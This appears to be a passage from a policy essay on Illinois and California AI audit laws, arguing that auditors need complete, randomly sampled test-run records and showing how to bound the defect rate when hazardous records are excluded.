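From January 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) requires developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only AI law in the United States with a third-party audit requirement. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on safety frameworks and public reports, and has a legal right of access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the task.

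It isn't clear whether this includes the records of individual test runs. The Act requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. An auditor could argue that nobody can verify a summary without the underlying records. A developer could reply that it only has to show that it did the assessment and published a summary.

The audit provisions contain no explicit rule on how to select records or on whether the list must be complete. They require audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use the first part of that phrase for their professional standards, which include rules on sampling, but the Act doesn't name a specific standard. The auditor's report must describe the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed. A good report would therefore disclose who picked the records, though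 the developer could redact that from the published version if it has grounds to.

The Act also requires the developer to keep the audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but its audit provisions set no such period for the test records. By the time the auditor arrives, a developer with a short retention policy could have deleted records from early in the year. If it then presented the remaining records as complete, it might breach the Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

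California took a different approach in two laws it enacted on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The text published on GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026) gives these organisations no right to see a developer's records and sets no rules for sampling. It also states that developers don't have to hire one or undergo an audit.

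The agency could still fill part of this gap. Applicants must submit their proposed methods, and the agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. The agency could ask applicants how they would draw a sample and check that a list is complete. The answers might matter in court, because an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Developers that expect a good result would have the most reason to volunteer, the same problem Khan and Carriquiry found among forensic examiners.

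The other California law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the official summary on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only registered auditors may conduct the audits it covers. They must be independent and give the audited company a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. The summary mentions no duty for developers to open their records and no rule for choosing which records to check. Even when an auditor has signed the statement and followed the required procedure, the list of records they worked from may be incomplete.

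More rules may follow. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". DLA Piper describes a federal discussion draft that would require large developers to hire federally licensed verification organisations. Because the Illinois audits don't start until 2028, the people who write audit standards in 2027 still have time to add a completeness check.

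### Why developers limit access

The Illinois law allows a developer to impose confidentiality, require the auditor to work on the developer's premises, and restrict note-taking and the copying or removal of materials. The permitted reasons include protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security and public safety.

Developers have reasonable concerns about releasing records. A transcript of a successful hacking run may contain a working attack, and one from a biology test may contain dangerous instructions. Test items can also lose their value if they leak, because later models may train on them.

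An auditor can sample at random and still respect most of these concerns. An auditor who draws 100 of 1,000 records sees a tenth of the sensitive material, and can read it in the developer's office. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked at OpenAI for six days and could still test whether the transcripts they received were complete. Checking completeness requires even less access, since a list of run numbers and start times contains little that is secret or dangerous.

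A ban on notes causes more difficulty, because an auditor who can't keep a copy of the list can't later prove which list the sample came from. A digital fingerprint of the list would solve this without revealing the contents, but the developer would have to let the auditor take it away. The auditor also needs to keep the seed, the number of records drawn and the number of defects. In California, the agency has to consider inadequate documentation when it writes its rules for suspending verification organisations. An organisation that accepted a strict ban on notes in Illinois might therefore put its Californian designation at risk.

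Some developers may want to exclude the most hazardous records altogether. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 records contain dangerous biological information, and the auditor may sample only from the other 950. If a sample of 100 contains no defects, the upper limit is 26 defects among the 950. In the worst case, all 50 excluded records are also defective, which raises the limit to 76 of the 1,000, or 7.6%. If a reviewer with the right security clearance reads all 50 and finds no defects, the limit falls to 2.6%. If the developer doesn't allow this, the auditor can report the 7.6% and explain that the excluded records account for 5 percentage points of it.
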